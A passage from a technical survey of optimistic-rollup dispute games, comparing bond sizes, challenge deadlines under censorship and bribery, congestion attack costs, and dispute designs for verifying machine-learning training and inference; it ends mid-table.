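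Lee probably overestimates how many challengers would bid. He finds that bidding pays if its fixed cost is below μ / (n + 1), or 0.2 ETH in this example. But μ / (n + 1) is the winner's average gain, and each bidder wins only one time in n, so the cost would have to be below μ / (n(n + 1)), or about 0.022 ETH. At Shoup's gas price, this buys 220,000 gas, less than half of what one bisection in BoLD uses. The auction may therefore fail for lack of bidders, but an attacker who challenges its own claim does not need an auction.

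Lee proposes two remedies. One holds the reward in escrow until every dispute over the claim has ended, then pays it out by a fixed rule. The other makes challengers commit to their decisions in secret and reveal them later, so that nobody can copy a challenge. Both make it harder to choose the winner after seeing who has challenged, but neither stops a proposer from challenging its own claim, because the proposer knows that the claim is false before anyone else does. The proposer can challenge first if the earliest challenger wins, or submit several challenges if all challengers share the reward.

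### Burning or paying out the forfeit

Withholding part of the forfeit from the winner addresses the problem directly. If a delay causes harm H, the part of the bond the attacker cannot recover should be at least H, so the bond must be at least H / (1 − α), where α is the share of the forfeit paid to the winner. Using Arbitrum's estimate of $3.27 million, or about 1,280 ETH, as H, the required bond is 2,560 ETH if the winner receives half the forfeit and 12,800 ETH if the winner receives 90%. No bond is large enough if the winner receives the whole forfeit, because the attacker can then recover all of it.

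The payout still has to cover the defender's costs. One full dispute on Arbitrum at 500 gwei costs the defender about 31 ETH in gas and 1 ETH in interest, or 0.8% of the 4,234 ETH the attacker forfeits. When bonds are large, a small share of the forfeited amount is therefore enough. When the bond is close to the cost of the defence, as in Shoup's proof-based design, nearly all of it has to go to the defender, which leaves little to deter a self-challenge.

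Arbitrum refunds gas separately and pays its 1% bounty only to people who post bonds at the lower levels. It also argues that paying out everything would lead honest parties to waste resources racing to make each move first. But if checking claims never pays, people may leave it to others. Arbitrum cites research by its own team which finds that, without a reward for checking, always checking is not a stable strategy for validators. The fee for proposers rewards one party for posting claims, not everyone who checks them.

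Burning the remainder prevents anyone from recovering it. Arbitrum instead sends it to the DAO, which could use it to compensate people whose withdrawals were delayed, but an attacker with enough influence over the DAO's votes could recover some of the money.

On other Arbitrum chains, the operator chooses the address that receives forfeited bonds. If the same people control that address and can post claims, they can delay the chain for little more than the cost of gas, however large the bond is.

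## Setting deadlines that survive censorship and congestion

A defender with the right answer and large enough bonds still loses if its moves reach Ethereum too late, which can happen if someone censors them or the network is congested. Most optimistic rollups allow about a week to cover both risks, and the designer has to decide whether that is too long or too short.

### Where the week comes from

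L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* explains that most of the week-long challenge period is there to leave time for disputes during a censorship attack on Ethereum itself. Without censorship, a dispute takes hours. L2BEAT says the biggest misconception about challenge periods is that they reflect the time needed to play the game.

Ethereum's validators lock up ETH, take turns proposing blocks, and vote on each other's blocks. An attacker who controls more than half of the locked ETH can outvote everyone else and drop any block that contains an honest move, which L2BEAT calls strong censorship. The attacker can then empty an optimistic rollup by keeping out every challenge to a false claim, though they still can't take ETH from an ordinary account, because a transfer needs the owner's signature.

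To stop such an attacker, the people who run Ethereum would have to agree on a version of the chain that excludes the censoring validators. L2BEAT sketches a timeline:

- During the first day, people notice the censorship.
- Over the next five days, they agree on, write and activate a hard fork, a change of rules that also destroys the censors' stake.
- On the last day, the honest party makes its moves.

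### How firm the week is

The timeline is based largely on one precedent. In *I think it's ok to allow stage 1 rollups shorter withdrawal windows*, Buterin notes that Ethereum's fastest emergency fork, in 2016, took six days. A commenter on L2BEAT's post counters that the fork over the hack of The DAO, an investment fund, took nearly a month.

Buterin thinks a hard fork may be unnecessary, since a minority of validators could start rejecting the censors' blocks without one, which would be quicker. But he expects an attacker of this size to attack the community's discussions too, which would slow the response. L2BEAT says that, as far as it knows, nobody has worked out the response in detail. One person replying to Buterin doubts that Ethereum would fork to rescue a rollup holding $20 million, and another opposes bailing out optimistic rollups at all.

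Intermittent censorship is harder to notice. If the defender has to make 35 moves on a seven-day clock, an attacker can delay each one by about five hours, and the clock will run out before the last move. The timeline works only if people recognise this pattern within a day. An attacker who still has a majority after the fork can also start again. L2BEAT suggests letting contracts read the date of the latest fork and extend their clocks, but Ethereum would first have to add that feature.

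Some deployed clocks are shorter than the timeline requires. Arbitrum One's challenge period is a fixed number of blocks, set on the assumption that each block takes 13 seconds. Blocks now take 12, so the period lasts 6 days and 8 hours, as L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* explains. After a six-day fork, the defender would have eight hours left to make moves that take about five. In the OP Stack, six days of censorship would outlast the defender's 3.5-day clock, and only the guardian could then stop the withdrawal. An auditor should check whether each deadline counts blocks or seconds.

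### The case for a shorter period

Most people who leave an optimistic rollup pay an intermediary, who gives them the money immediately and waits out the week for them. A representative of Across, a service that arranges such transfers, told Buterin that fees can reach 2% when a lot of money leaves a rollup at once. He estimated 0.25% for a one-day wait and 0.02% for an hour. Another provider expected a one-day wait to cut fees by only 20 to 30%.

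Buterin proposed a wait of one to two days for rollups whose security council can already overrule the game, provided any council member could extend it to a week or more. Ethereum's longest failure, a chain split in 2016, lasted about 12 hours. If a failure that long began just after the only honest party had slept for eight hours, four hours of a one-day wait would remain. Buterin concedes that one day is too short for a newcomer to set up a node and check the software before risking 3,600 ETH.

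L2BEAT, which rates rollups by how much they depend on trusted parties, then lowered its minimum challenge period from seven days to five for Stage 1, the rating for rollups with such a council. It allows one day for bribery and four days for network failures, and those four days are eight times Buterin's 12 hours. The minimum is still seven days for Stage 2, which aims at the same security as Ethereum.

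An earlier L2BEAT estimate assumed that 99% of block producers refuse the defender's transactions but accept other producers' blocks. A move then has a 1% chance of getting into each block, and needs about 916 blocks, or three hours, for a 99.99% chance of being included. L2BEAT multiplied this by 35 moves to get about 4.5 days.

That is far too cautious for a chess clock, which limits only the total time a player uses. If each block has a 1% chance of including the defender's move, 35 moves take about 12 hours on average, with less than a one in 10,000 chance of taking more than 21 hours. The week is therefore much longer than the defender needs against block producers who refuse its moves on principle. Producers who take bribes are harder to plan for, because an attacker with enough money can bribe all of them.

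### Bidding for each block

Berger and colleagues model bribery as an auction repeated in every block. The defender must get N moves onto the chain, one at a time, within T blocks. In each block:

1. The defender offers the block's proposer a tip for including its next move.
2. The attacker sees the offer and makes its own for leaving the move out.
3. The proposer takes the higher offer, or the attacker's if they are equal. Only the winner pays.

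The defender wins the game by winning N blocks. The attacker wins by taking T − N + 1 blocks, because too few then remain for the defender. If the attacker has a budget of A and the defender a budget of B, the attacker can force a win exactly when

A ≥ (T − N + 1)/N × B.

The proof gives each side a simple strategy. If A is below this threshold, the defender offers B/N in every block, so it can afford all N moves. The attacker has to win T − N + 1 blocks at a price of at least B/N each, which costs more than A in total, so the defender wins.

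Now suppose A is at or above the threshold. The attacker matches every offer of B/N or less and lets every higher offer through. The defender cannot win N blocks, because each costs more than B/N, so the total would exceed B. The attacker can afford to win T − N + 1 blocks, because each costs at most B/N. One side must reach its target by the last block, so the attacker wins.

With ten blocks, two moves and a defence budget of $10, the threshold is 9/2 × $10 = $45. An attacker with $44 cannot match nine offers of $5.

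### What it takes to protect $10 billion

Berger and colleagues apply this to BoLD, with about 50,000 blocks in a week and at most about 60 honest moves. They assume an attacker would spend up to the $10 billion it could steal from Arbitrum. The ratio is 49,941/60, or 832, so the defender needs $12 million, enough to tip $200,000 on each move.

About 2% of proposers use Ethereum's default software instead of selling to the highest bidder. This software fills blocks in order of tip per unit of gas, so to keep a move out, the attacker must fill the block with transactions that pay a higher rate. A BoLD move uses about 0.5 million gas, and the paper assumes a limit of 30 million per block, so this costs the attacker about 60 times the defender's tip.

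If the defender offers the same tip throughout, the attacker's cheapest response is to give up 59 of the 1,000 default blocks and win every other block. This costs the attacker (49,000 + 60 × 941)/60, or about 1,758, times the defender's budget. The defender's best possible bidding raises this multiple to 1,786, and the defender needs $5.6 million.

Validators have since raised the gas limit, which helps the defender because the attacker must fill more space. If tips stay constant, a limit of 36 million reduces the budget to about $5.2 million, and a limit of 60 million, twice the paper's figure, reduces it to $3.7 million.

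Berger and colleagues also consider a committee of about 20 validators, any one of whom can get a move into the block. The defender offers one tip, shared among the members who include the move. A member who expects everyone else to take the attacker's bribe could collect the whole tip alone, so the attacker has to offer each of the 20 about as much as the whole tip. This divides the defender's required budget by 20, to $0.6 million.

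The table repeats the sums for a one-day period of 7,200 blocks. All figures assume an attacker with $10 billion.

| Situation | Defence budget, one week | Defence budget, one day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 moves, every proposer takes bribes | $12 million | $84 million |
| 60 moves, 2% of proposers follow default rules | $5.6 million | $38–49 million |
| 60 moves, committee of 20 | $0.6 million | $4.3 million |
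| 4 moves, every proposer takes bribes | $0.8 million | $5.6 million |
| 1 move, every proposer takes bribes | $0.2 million | $1.4 million |

Cutting the number of moves helps as much as a committee would. The four-move row follows a suggestion in the replies to L2BEAT's first post that players publish 4,095 intermediate hashes per move, so that no player needs more than four moves.

L2BEAT bases its one-day allowance on the last row. L2BEAT's *Cont* assumes that the first honest move automatically extends the deadline to seven days, so only that move has to get through on the first day. But as a reply to Buterin points out, the attacker can save its money for the later moves. The defender then needs up to $1.4 million for the first tip and $12 million for the rest, so the short period adds to the weekly budget.

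For its five-day minimum, L2BEAT assumed an attacker with $100 billion and accepted a first tip of about $14 million. Without an automatic extension, a defender who had lost four days to a network failure would need about $840 million to get all 60 moves through in the remaining day against that attacker.

Unlike bonds, tips also aren't returned to the winner. L2BEAT concludes that the defender's advantage has to be much larger for tips than for bonds.

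### What the model leaves out

The auction model assumes that proposers care only about the current block. That is reasonable for someone with a single validator, since Ethereum picks proposers at random. But a company that runs thousands of validators will propose many blocks during the week. It might refuse bribes to protect its reputation or the value of its ETH, or it might sell the attacker a whole week's censorship at a discount.

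The model also covers one dispute at a time, while an attacker in BoLD can open several. A second false claim that doubled the honest moves to 120 would raise the weekly budget from $12 million to $24 million and require the attacker to post another 3,600 ETH bond. The increase would be smaller if the defender could put moves from both disputes into the same block.

The defender's budget is enough only if the defender offers high tips from the first block. If it loses a day, either by offering ordinary tips before it realises that someone is censoring it or by computing hashes, it needs $14 million for the remaining six days.

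The attacker can combine bribes with other attacks. A reply to L2BEAT's *Cont* describes an attacker who first floods the defender's computer with traffic, then tries to push the defender's transaction out of the queue, and bribes proposers only while the transaction is waiting. An attacker could also bet on the price of ETH or the rollup's token falling, so the $10 billion is not a firm ceiling.

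Finally, the model includes tips but not the base fee, the compulsory part of the gas price. That fee rises when blocks are full, so an attacker could not outbid the defender in many default blocks in a row. Berger and colleagues suspect that some combination of tips and base-fee manipulation might still help the attacker, but leave the question open.

### Inclusion lists are not coming soon

The committee in the table is modelled on fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL). In *EIP-7805*, Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues describe a system in which a group of validators is chosen for each block, and each member publishes a list of transactions it has seen waiting. The proposer has to take these lists into account, and the validators who vote on the block keep copies to check the block against. The technical specification, Ethereum's *EIP-7805*, sets the committee at 16 members, which would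 raise the weekly budget from $0.6 million to about $0.75 million.

FOCIL would protect the defender less than this suggests. Instead of bribing 16 members, an attacker could bribe the proposer to produce no block. If enough proposers agreed, the game would again be close to the basic auction, although the attacker would also have to compensate them for lost block rewards. A participant in the *EIP-7805* discussion thread found another weakness. If every member ranks transactions by tip, the lists will be nearly identical and together hold only 8 KiB of distinct transactions instead of 128 KiB. An attacker could then keep a move off every list by submitting 8 KiB of transactions with higher tips.

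Ethereum's *Hegotá* page listed FOCIL as the main feature of the Hegotá upgrade, expected in the second quarter of 2027. According to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), developers agreed on December 3, 2026 to drop it and focus on protecting against quantum computers. All six teams that write Ethereum's execution software supported the decision, which still needs formal approval. A designer setting deadlines now should therefore budget for $12 million, or about half that if the 2% estimate still holds, and treat the figures below $1 million as a possible later saving.

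### Filling the blocks

An attacker can also keep moves out by buying the block space they need. The base fee rises by 12.5% after each full block, so the cost soon becomes unmanageable. The table assumes a starting base fee of 1 gwei, a block limit of 30 million gas, and an attacker who buys all of every block.

| Full blocks in a row | Time | Total cost | Base fee afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
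| 50 | 10 minutes | 86 ETH | 361 gwei |
| 100 | 20 minutes | 31,000 ETH | 130,000 gwei |
| 170 | 34 minutes | 119 million ETH | 500 million gwei |

The attack in the last row would cost roughly all the ether in existence. Nobody can afford to fill every block for an hour, let alone a week, but filling them for ten minutes is affordable. An attacker with less than 100 ETH could block a decisive move that a defender leaves until the last ten minutes, so the defender's software should aim to finish at least an hour early.

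Keeping gas expensive is easier than filling every block, but it still costs too much to be a sensible attack. The base fee stays level when blocks are half full, so holding it at 500 gwei for a week would cost 7.5 ETH per block, or about 378,000 ETH in total, if the attacker bought all that gas itself. The defender could still get its moves in by paying the higher price, which would come to about 31 ETH for a full three-level dispute on Arbitrum. A defender is at risk if its software caps the gas price at a fixed level or its account holds only enough ETH for a normal week, so an auditor should check both.

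An attacker can spend much less by waiting for other people to drive up fees than by driving them up alone. *Unaligned Incentives* (Chaliasos, Swann and colleagues, 2025) describes how this kind of price rise affected blobs, the separately priced data space that rollups use on Ethereum. A blob usually costs almost nothing, but a wave of inscriptions, in which people wrote data into large numbers of transactions, temporarily drove up the price and disrupted rollups. The effects were similar to those of an attack, although nobody intended one.

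Ordinary dispute moves use gas rather than blobs, so that spike would not have made them unaffordable. But the four-move game would be vulnerable because it puts its hashes in blobs. Such a game needs a second way to post its hashes, or enough time to wait for the price to fall.

### Cheaper congestion on rollups

Chaliasos and colleagues found that an attacker can congest the rollups themselves for very little money by sending transactions that contain a lot of random data but require almost no computation. Random data doesn't compress, so these transactions use up the space the rollup has for posting data to Ethereum. They use so little of the rollup's gas that its base fee doesn't rise.

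On most of the rollups in the study, an attacker could spend less than 2 ETH to shut out other users for up to 30 minutes. On three of them, the attacker could continue indefinitely for about 0.8 to 2.7 ETH an hour. Arbitrum was much harder to attack because it processes transactions roughly in order of arrival and raises its gas price quickly when demand exceeds a set rate.

A dispute on Ethereum can continue while this happens, since its moves don't go through the rollup. Chains that use another rollup as their base layer are more exposed. If that rollup had the flaw, blocking ordinary transactions for a week would cost between 134 and 454 ETH, compared with the billions of dollars in Berger and colleagues' auction. The defender could still try to outbid the attacker, but the week-long deadline would offer far less protection than on Ethereum. All the affected teams have since applied at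 least one fix, so an auditor should test the current fee rules instead of relying on these prices. A minimum blob price of 0.1 gwei would also help, reducing the congestion the attacker could afford from 150 Ethereum blocks to about 25.

The study's second attack fills a block with transactions that are hard to prove but use little gas. This can delay the block's final confirmation by more than eight hours, 94 times the normal wait. In a game that allows one day for a proof, the same slowdown would make the defender miss the deadline if an ordinary proof takes more than about 15 minutes. Chaliasos and colleagues recommend charging separately for data, computing and proving, so that whoever makes a block hard to prove pays for the proof. Until a rollup does this, its deadline has to leave enough time to prove the hardest block an attacker can build.

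## Running the same attack against each design

A designer can compare dispute games by giving the attacker the same budget in each and looking at what bond the defender posts, what else it has to spend or lock up, how long the dispute takes, and what happens if the defender runs out of money. Nehab and colleagues calculated the first three for an attacker who burns 3 million ETH. They considered such an attack conceivable because Arbitrum's game then protected almost twice that much. They also designed Dave and PRT, which make up half of the comparison.

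| Design | Bond (ETH) | Further outlay (ETH) | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| PRT, one level | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

### Checking the figures

In Dave, the attacker can post a million false claims at 3 ETH each. Without censorship, 47 rounds of three matches at 0.05 ETH each cost 7.05 ETH and take 35 days, which matches the table. With full censorship, 67 rounds would cost about 10 ETH and take 50 days.

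In PRT, the same money buys 3 million false claims at 1 ETH each. A knockout tournament among that many claims takes 22 rounds, and the defender plays one match in each, for 1.1 ETH. The tournament takes 22 weeks if winners go straight to their next match, but could take 44 weeks if the clocks restart in every round.

The figure for three-level BoLD is the attacker's 3 million ETH divided by 6.5, roughly the resource ratio that Arbitrum publishes. Calculating from the bonds gives nearly the same result. The attacker can post 833 false claims at 3,600 ETH each, and the defender has to answer with 833 lower-level bonds of 555 ETH each, or about 462,000 ETH in total. The 13.4% that Nehab and colleagues give elsewhere seems to be the defender's share of both sides' spending, since 1 / (1 + 6.46) is 13.4%.

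For single-level BoLD, they assume 3,000 false claims that cost 1 ETH each to answer. Shoup, one of BoLD's designers, gets the same total as the rival team, about 4,000 ETH, with a bond of 2,000 ETH. He objects that *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* includes only three-level BoLD, at 150,000 ETH, when it compares the games under an attack of 1 million ETH. His formula gives about 2,300 ETH for a single-level game. His objection is fair because Dave also needs validity proofs to work with one level, but Arbitrum runs the three-level version.

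The table also combines different kinds of expense. Dave's 7 ETH pays for gas, while nearly all of the cost in three-level BoLD is bonds. In both cases, the defender needs the money during the dispute. Dave's estimate also uses a gas price of 100 gwei, while Arbitrum's ratio uses 500. At 500 gwei, Dave's defender would need 35 ETH for gas, and the defender in single-level BoLD would need about 20,000 ETH with bonds of 1,000 ETH. The three-level figure would hardly change.

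None of the delays include censorship. A week of it adds about a week in BoLD and PRT but 15 days in Dave.

The comparison also leaves out computing power. At Dave's estimate of an hour per proof, 3,000 false claims in single-level BoLD could require 3,000 hours of proving. Finishing within a day would take 125 machines, whereas Dave's defender never needs more than three.

### The 51% estimate for the OP Stack

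Nehab and colleagues, who work on a competing design, write that an OP Stack defender needs at least 51% of what the attacker is willing to burn. They credit the estimate to Donno's article *Fraud Proof Wars*. Devcon's page *Luca Donno* lists him as a researcher at L2BEAT, so the estimate comes from outside the competing teams.

Under the rules in Base's *Bond Incentives*, each answer requires a bond about 9.5% larger than the bond on the claim it answers. A defender who has to answer 3 million ETH in false claims therefore needs about 3.28 million ETH, not the 1.53 million ETH that the 51% figure implies if taken literally.

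The most likely explanation is that 51%, like 13.4%, is the defender's share of both sides' combined money. The bonds alone give a similar share of 52.3%. In their later forum post, Dave's designers use about 100% of the attacker's outlay, which fits the contract much better than 51%. Their one-week delay is too short, though, because a fight to full depth can take more than 11 days even if the defender always replies within minutes.

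### How large an attack a given defender can survive

The same calculation can start from the defender's budget. Suppose the honest side can raise 10,000 ETH, and assume a gas price of 100 gwei for the single-level games.

| Design | Bond (ETH) | Largest attack the defender can survive (ETH) |
|---|---|---|
| OP Stack | 0.08 to 60 per move | 9,100 |
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 | 41,000 |
| BoLD, one level | 2,000 | 12 million |
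| "Single round Dave" | 500 | 59 million |
| PRT (one level) and Dave | 1 to 3 | More than all the ETH in existence |

"Single round Dave" is Shoup's name for a variant of BoLD that plays a separate match against each false claim, at the same time. BoLD writes every bisection to new storage on Ethereum, which is expensive. Separate matches avoid most of that expense, cutting the cost of answering a false claim from 1.3 ETH to 0.08 ETH. Against a 3 million ETH attack, the defender would need about 1,000 ETH, a quarter of what single-level BoLD requires. The dispute would end as quickly as in BoLD, but the defender might have to produce about 6,000 proofs.

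Removing the extra levels therefore saves far more ETH than switching to a tournament. It cuts the defender's total against the 3-million-ETH attack from about 465,000 ETH to 4,000 ETH. Dave cuts it further to 10 ETH, which matters most to someone defending a rollup alone.

### Small attacks

Offchain Labs' comparison uses much smaller attacks, which favour BoLD. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims, combined with censorship, could keep a single-level PRT tournament going for five weeks, compared with two weeks for BoLD. Without censorship, PRT could take four weeks and BoLD one.

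With L levels and N false claims in each tournament, they put PRT's delay without censorship at

⌈log2(1 + N)⌉^L

challenge periods, where the brackets mean rounding up. Eight false claims at two levels give 4², or 16 weeks, and four at three levels give 3³, or 27 weeks. They estimate that either attack takes fewer than 80 bonds.

This estimate can be checked by counting the claims in the two-level attack. Nine top-level claims play eight matches, and each match opens a tournament among nine finer claims. The attacker therefore posts 8 false claims at the top and at most 71 of the 72 finer ones, since at least one belongs to the defender. If every bond were 1 ETH, the attacker could delay the result by almost four months for less than 80 ETH.

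Dave now uses only one level and a single allowance for censorship over the whole dispute, which addresses part of this criticism. The table shows how many days each game takes without censorship.

| False claims | BoLD | PRT, one level | Dave | Dave, proposed shorter rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| 8 | 7 | 28 | 22 | 12 |
| 1 million | 7 | 140 | 35 | 20 |

The last BoLD entry is theoretical because a million claims would require 3.6 billion ETH in bonds. The row for eight claims relies on Shoup's calculation that eight false claims can force 29 rounds in Dave. Dave clearly performs better than PRT against large attacks, but eight false claims still delay it for three weeks, and it takes longer than PRT to handle a single silent claim.

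Dave's low bond also causes trouble in these small attacks. Suppose people are waiting to withdraw 1 million ETH that could earn 5% a year elsewhere. One false claim costs the attacker 3 ETH and adds almost nine days to the usual week, so the people waiting lose about 1,200 ETH. The full attack, using 3 million ETH, adds four weeks and costs them about 3,900 ETH, so the first 3 ETH do almost a third of the damage. Dave has room to raise its bond, which would discourage this but make Dave less appealing to defenders with little money.

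### Cartesi's case against validity-proof games

*The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man* (Coutinho and Teixeira, 2025) compares Dave with games that end a dispute with a validity proof instead of bisection. It gives Dave's bond as 1 ETH and its delay as three to five weeks under a multi-billion-dollar attack. The paper's summary gives three weeks as the maximum, but that figure depends on the shorter rounds, which nobody has fully analysed.

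The rollup BOB used Kailua. Each claim covered 12 hours of transactions, divided into 3,600 slices, and required a bond of 0.5 ETH. An attacker could post 3,600 false claims, each wrong in a different slice, and the defender would have to prove every slice. A defender with a hundredth of the necessary computing power would keep the funds safe, but the chain would run at a hundredth of its normal speed for as long as the attack lasted. Kailua's delay grows in proportion to the attacker's spending, while Dave's grows only logarithmically.

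However, the attacker must post 1,800 ETH in bonds for each 12-hour claim, or $3.6 million at $2,000 per ETH. At Coutinho and Teixeira's price of $0.33 per block, proving the whole claim would cost the defender about $7,100. If the defender can buy that much computing power, the attacker must lock up about 500 times as much as the defender spends. Coutinho and Teixeira reply that an attacker could refute its own claims and recover the bonds, which would leave honest provers unpaid.

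A commenter who recommended Kailua to Shoup had already answered the concern about computing power by pointing out that someone who needs a large proof can split it into many small orders on a proving market and combine the results. Coutinho and Teixeira object that the defender then has to trust the proving service to deliver. Their criticism is strongest for a defender who has to do everything alone, which is the case Dave was built for.

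### What the attacker gains if the defence fails

Coutinho calls an exhaustion attack "proof of whale" because the richer side wins whether or not its claim is true. If the defender drops out of BoLD or the OP Stack's game, a false claim can win and the attacker can take all the rollup's funds, unless a security council steps in first.

The attack costs much more in BoLD, even when it succeeds. Only one of 833 rival top-level claims can win, so the attacker forfeits the other 832 bonds. Coutinho expects a winning attacker in the OP Stack's game to recover its own bonds and take the defender's too.

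A 3-million-ETH attack on BoLD is useful mainly as a stress test. It is unlikely in practice because the attacker would have to steal about that much to break even, and Shoup counted roughly 1 million ETH in Arbitrum One's bridge in April 2025, though that count probably excludes other tokens. A smaller attack on a poorly funded defence is more plausible. If the honest side had only 10,000 ETH, an attacker could beat it with a little over 41,000 ETH and still make a large profit.

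A defender in Dave can also lose everything, for example if they cannot raise 10 ETH or run three machines. But once they have those resources, a richer attacker can only prolong the dispute. Nehab and colleagues argue that "a modest cost to liveness is preferable" to a game that a rich attacker can win.

### Bounded delay or a cheap defence

Each team has called the other's design unworkable. Alvarez and colleagues saw no obvious way to make Cartesi's 2022 game "an acceptably practical system", because they considered a four-month delay unacceptable. Coutinho wrote that no choice of bonds would make three-level BoLD reasonable. The outside comparisons are not fully independent either, since Delphi Digital's *Dispute Resolution Comparison for Optimistic Rollups (ARDC Research Deliverable)* was commissioned research for the Arbitrum community.

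Offchain Labs holds that a dispute must end within a fixed time and that honest parties can pool their money to pay for it. It argues that everyone with funds on the Arbitrum chain has a reason to contribute, because a successful defence saves those funds. Cartesi's researchers want a lone defender to be able to win however much money the attacker has, and they accept some delay in return.

Coutinho overlooks these depositors when objecting that a winning defender gets none of the money at stake. But the money they want to protect is stuck on the rollup during the dispute, so they would have to contribute within days from funds they hold on Ethereum. A pool that already holds enough ETH is much stronger evidence for Arbitrum's position than the value of the deposits.

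The two teams also build for different users. Arbitrum One has a treasury that can fund a defence and many users who need withdrawals to arrive on time, so it benefits greatly from a fixed time limit. Cartesi designed PRT for rollups that run a single application and that anyone should be able to defend with a laptop. Such a rollup may have no treasury, and its users may prefer waiting five weeks to relying on strangers to put up thousands of ETH.

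## Measuring the cost of a dispute over machine-learning computation

Arbitrum put the computing cost of one sub-dispute on a rollup at about $2.50, so the defender worries mainly about gas and bonds. When the dispute is over training or running a neural network, computing can become the largest cost. A challenger may have to repeat weeks of training on expensive processors to find out whether a claim is false.

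A neural network applies a long series of operators, such as matrix multiplications, to an input and to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. One run through all the operators is a forward pass. Inference, the use of a trained model, consists of forward passes. A training step makes a forward pass, works backwards to compute how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer state, which holds the running averages used in the next adjustment.

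A contract cannot run even one large operator. *opML* (Conway, So et al., 2024), which describes a dispute game for neural networks, estimates that a simple multiplication of two 1,000 × 1,000 integer matrices would use over 3 billion gas, enough to fill 50 Ethereum blocks at a limit of 60 million gas each.

### Finding the wrong step, then the wrong operator

In Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, a design from the company Gensyn, a client hires at least two trainers to do the same job. If their results differ, a referee finds the error as follows:

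1. Each trainer has saved checkpoints at N evenly spaced points and sends their hashes. The referee finds the first one that differs.
2. Both trainers rerun the stretch leading up to that point, starting from the last checkpoint they agree on, and hash N states within it. They repeat this until a single training step remains.
3. Both rerun that step and hash a record of each operator, including its inputs and outputs. The referee checks these hashes against the disputed checkpoint and finds the first operator on which the trainers differ.
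4. Both reveal their records of that operator.

The trainers send all N hashes at once because N is small enough to make bisection unnecessary.

The referee often doesn't need to compute anything. If the two records describe different operators, it compares them with the model the client ordered. If the inputs differ, a Merkle proof or the agreed record of an earlier operator shows which input is genuine. The referee runs the operator only if the trainers agree on the inputs but disagree on the output. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the computing and communication needed to rerun the whole step.

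### Storing checkpoints or repeating the work

Suppose a training run has 8,000 steps and N is 20. The first search narrows the dispute to 400 steps, the second to 20, and the third to one. Each trainer reruns 400 + 20 + 1 = 421 steps, or 5.3% of the training. In general, the share of training rerun is at most 1/N + 1/N² + …, which equals 1/(N − 1).

More checkpoints mean less repeated work but more storage. The table shows this tradeoff for a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) stored as 32-bit numbers. The third column assumes the original training took 30 days.

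| Checkpoints per level | Training repeated | Time to repeat it | Storage, weights only | Storage with optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.3% | 38 hours | 640 GB | 1.9 TB |
| 50 | 2.0% | 15 hours | 1.6 TB | 4.8 TB |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7 hours | 3.2 TB | 9.6 TB |

Arun and colleagues estimate that 20 checkpoints take a few hundred gigabytes and 100 take a few terabytes, but they count only the weights. To resume exactly, a trainer using Adam, the common training method they assume, also needs the optimizer state, which is twice the size of the weights. Full checkpoints therefore need three times as much storage as they estimate.

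Hashing the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor. Hashing 100 checkpoints therefore takes about 25 minutes, and hashing after each of 10,000 steps would take about 42 hours. The actual times are somewhat longer, because Verde's final checkpoint format also includes hashes of all the data passed between operators in the checkpointed step.

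Stored data helps only if the claimant still has it when the dispute starts. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a system that proves randomly chosen parts of an inference. The system can later extend its check to the whole computation, but only if the worker has kept its records, and it does not yet have a contract that obliges the worker to keep them. A dispute game should require claimants to keep their checkpoints until the last possible dispute has ended.

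### Getting the same answer on every machine

Two honest trainers can get different results because computers round after each floating-point operation, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most neural networks, split long sums among parallel threads, and different GPUs may add the parts in different orders. Even a small difference in the result changes the hash, so an honest trainer could appear to have cheated.

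Verde's library of reproducible operators, RepOps, makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. This slows the work down:

| Model | GPU | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

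Trainers incur this overhead on every job, whether or not a dispute follows. It is measured against ordinary 32-bit software, so it is larger for a provider that would otherwise use faster 16-bit arithmetic. RepOps also supports only one GPU per trainer, and Arun and colleagues could not fully train the 8-billion-parameter model because their GPUs lacked the memory. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the resources needed to dispute a large training run spread over many GPUs.

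opML avoids the problem with fixed-point arithmetic, which can reduce the model's accuracy slightly, and with software that handles floating-point numbers identically on every machine. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for disputing inference results, specifies the GPU type, driver and software for each request. This lets everyone use ordinary GPU code, but only people with the right hardware can check a result.

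### Allowing for small differences

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) let claimants use different GPUs by accepting results that differ only by normal rounding. They ran sample inputs on four types of GPU, recorded how much each operator's output varied, and set the acceptance thresholds at three times the largest differences.

To dispute a result, the challenger reruns the model and compares the outputs. The claimant divides the model into N consecutive slices and posts hashes of each slice's inputs and outputs. The challenger picks the first slice whose output differs by more than the threshold, and the claimant divides that slice again. They repeat this until the slice contains only one operator.

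TAO has two ways to check that operator. The one that takes less computation uses a theoretical limit on rounding error, and the claimant must prove that its output lies within the limit. This requires no trust in other people, but for language models the limit is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the differences that actually occur. If the output is within the limit, a committee reruns the operator and votes using the tighter thresholds. The result then depends on a majority of the committee being honest, which is a stronger assumption than needing one honest party.

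The committee matters because an attacker can exploit the looser theoretical limit. Yao and colleagues tried to change the output of the language model Qwen3-8B by altering its intermediate values. Up to 2.4% of attempts in a test group succeeded while staying within the researchers' preferred version of the theoretical limit, and none succeeded within the committee's thresholds.

They measured the following dispute costs with N = 2:

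| Model | Rounds | Gas | Challenger's computing, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
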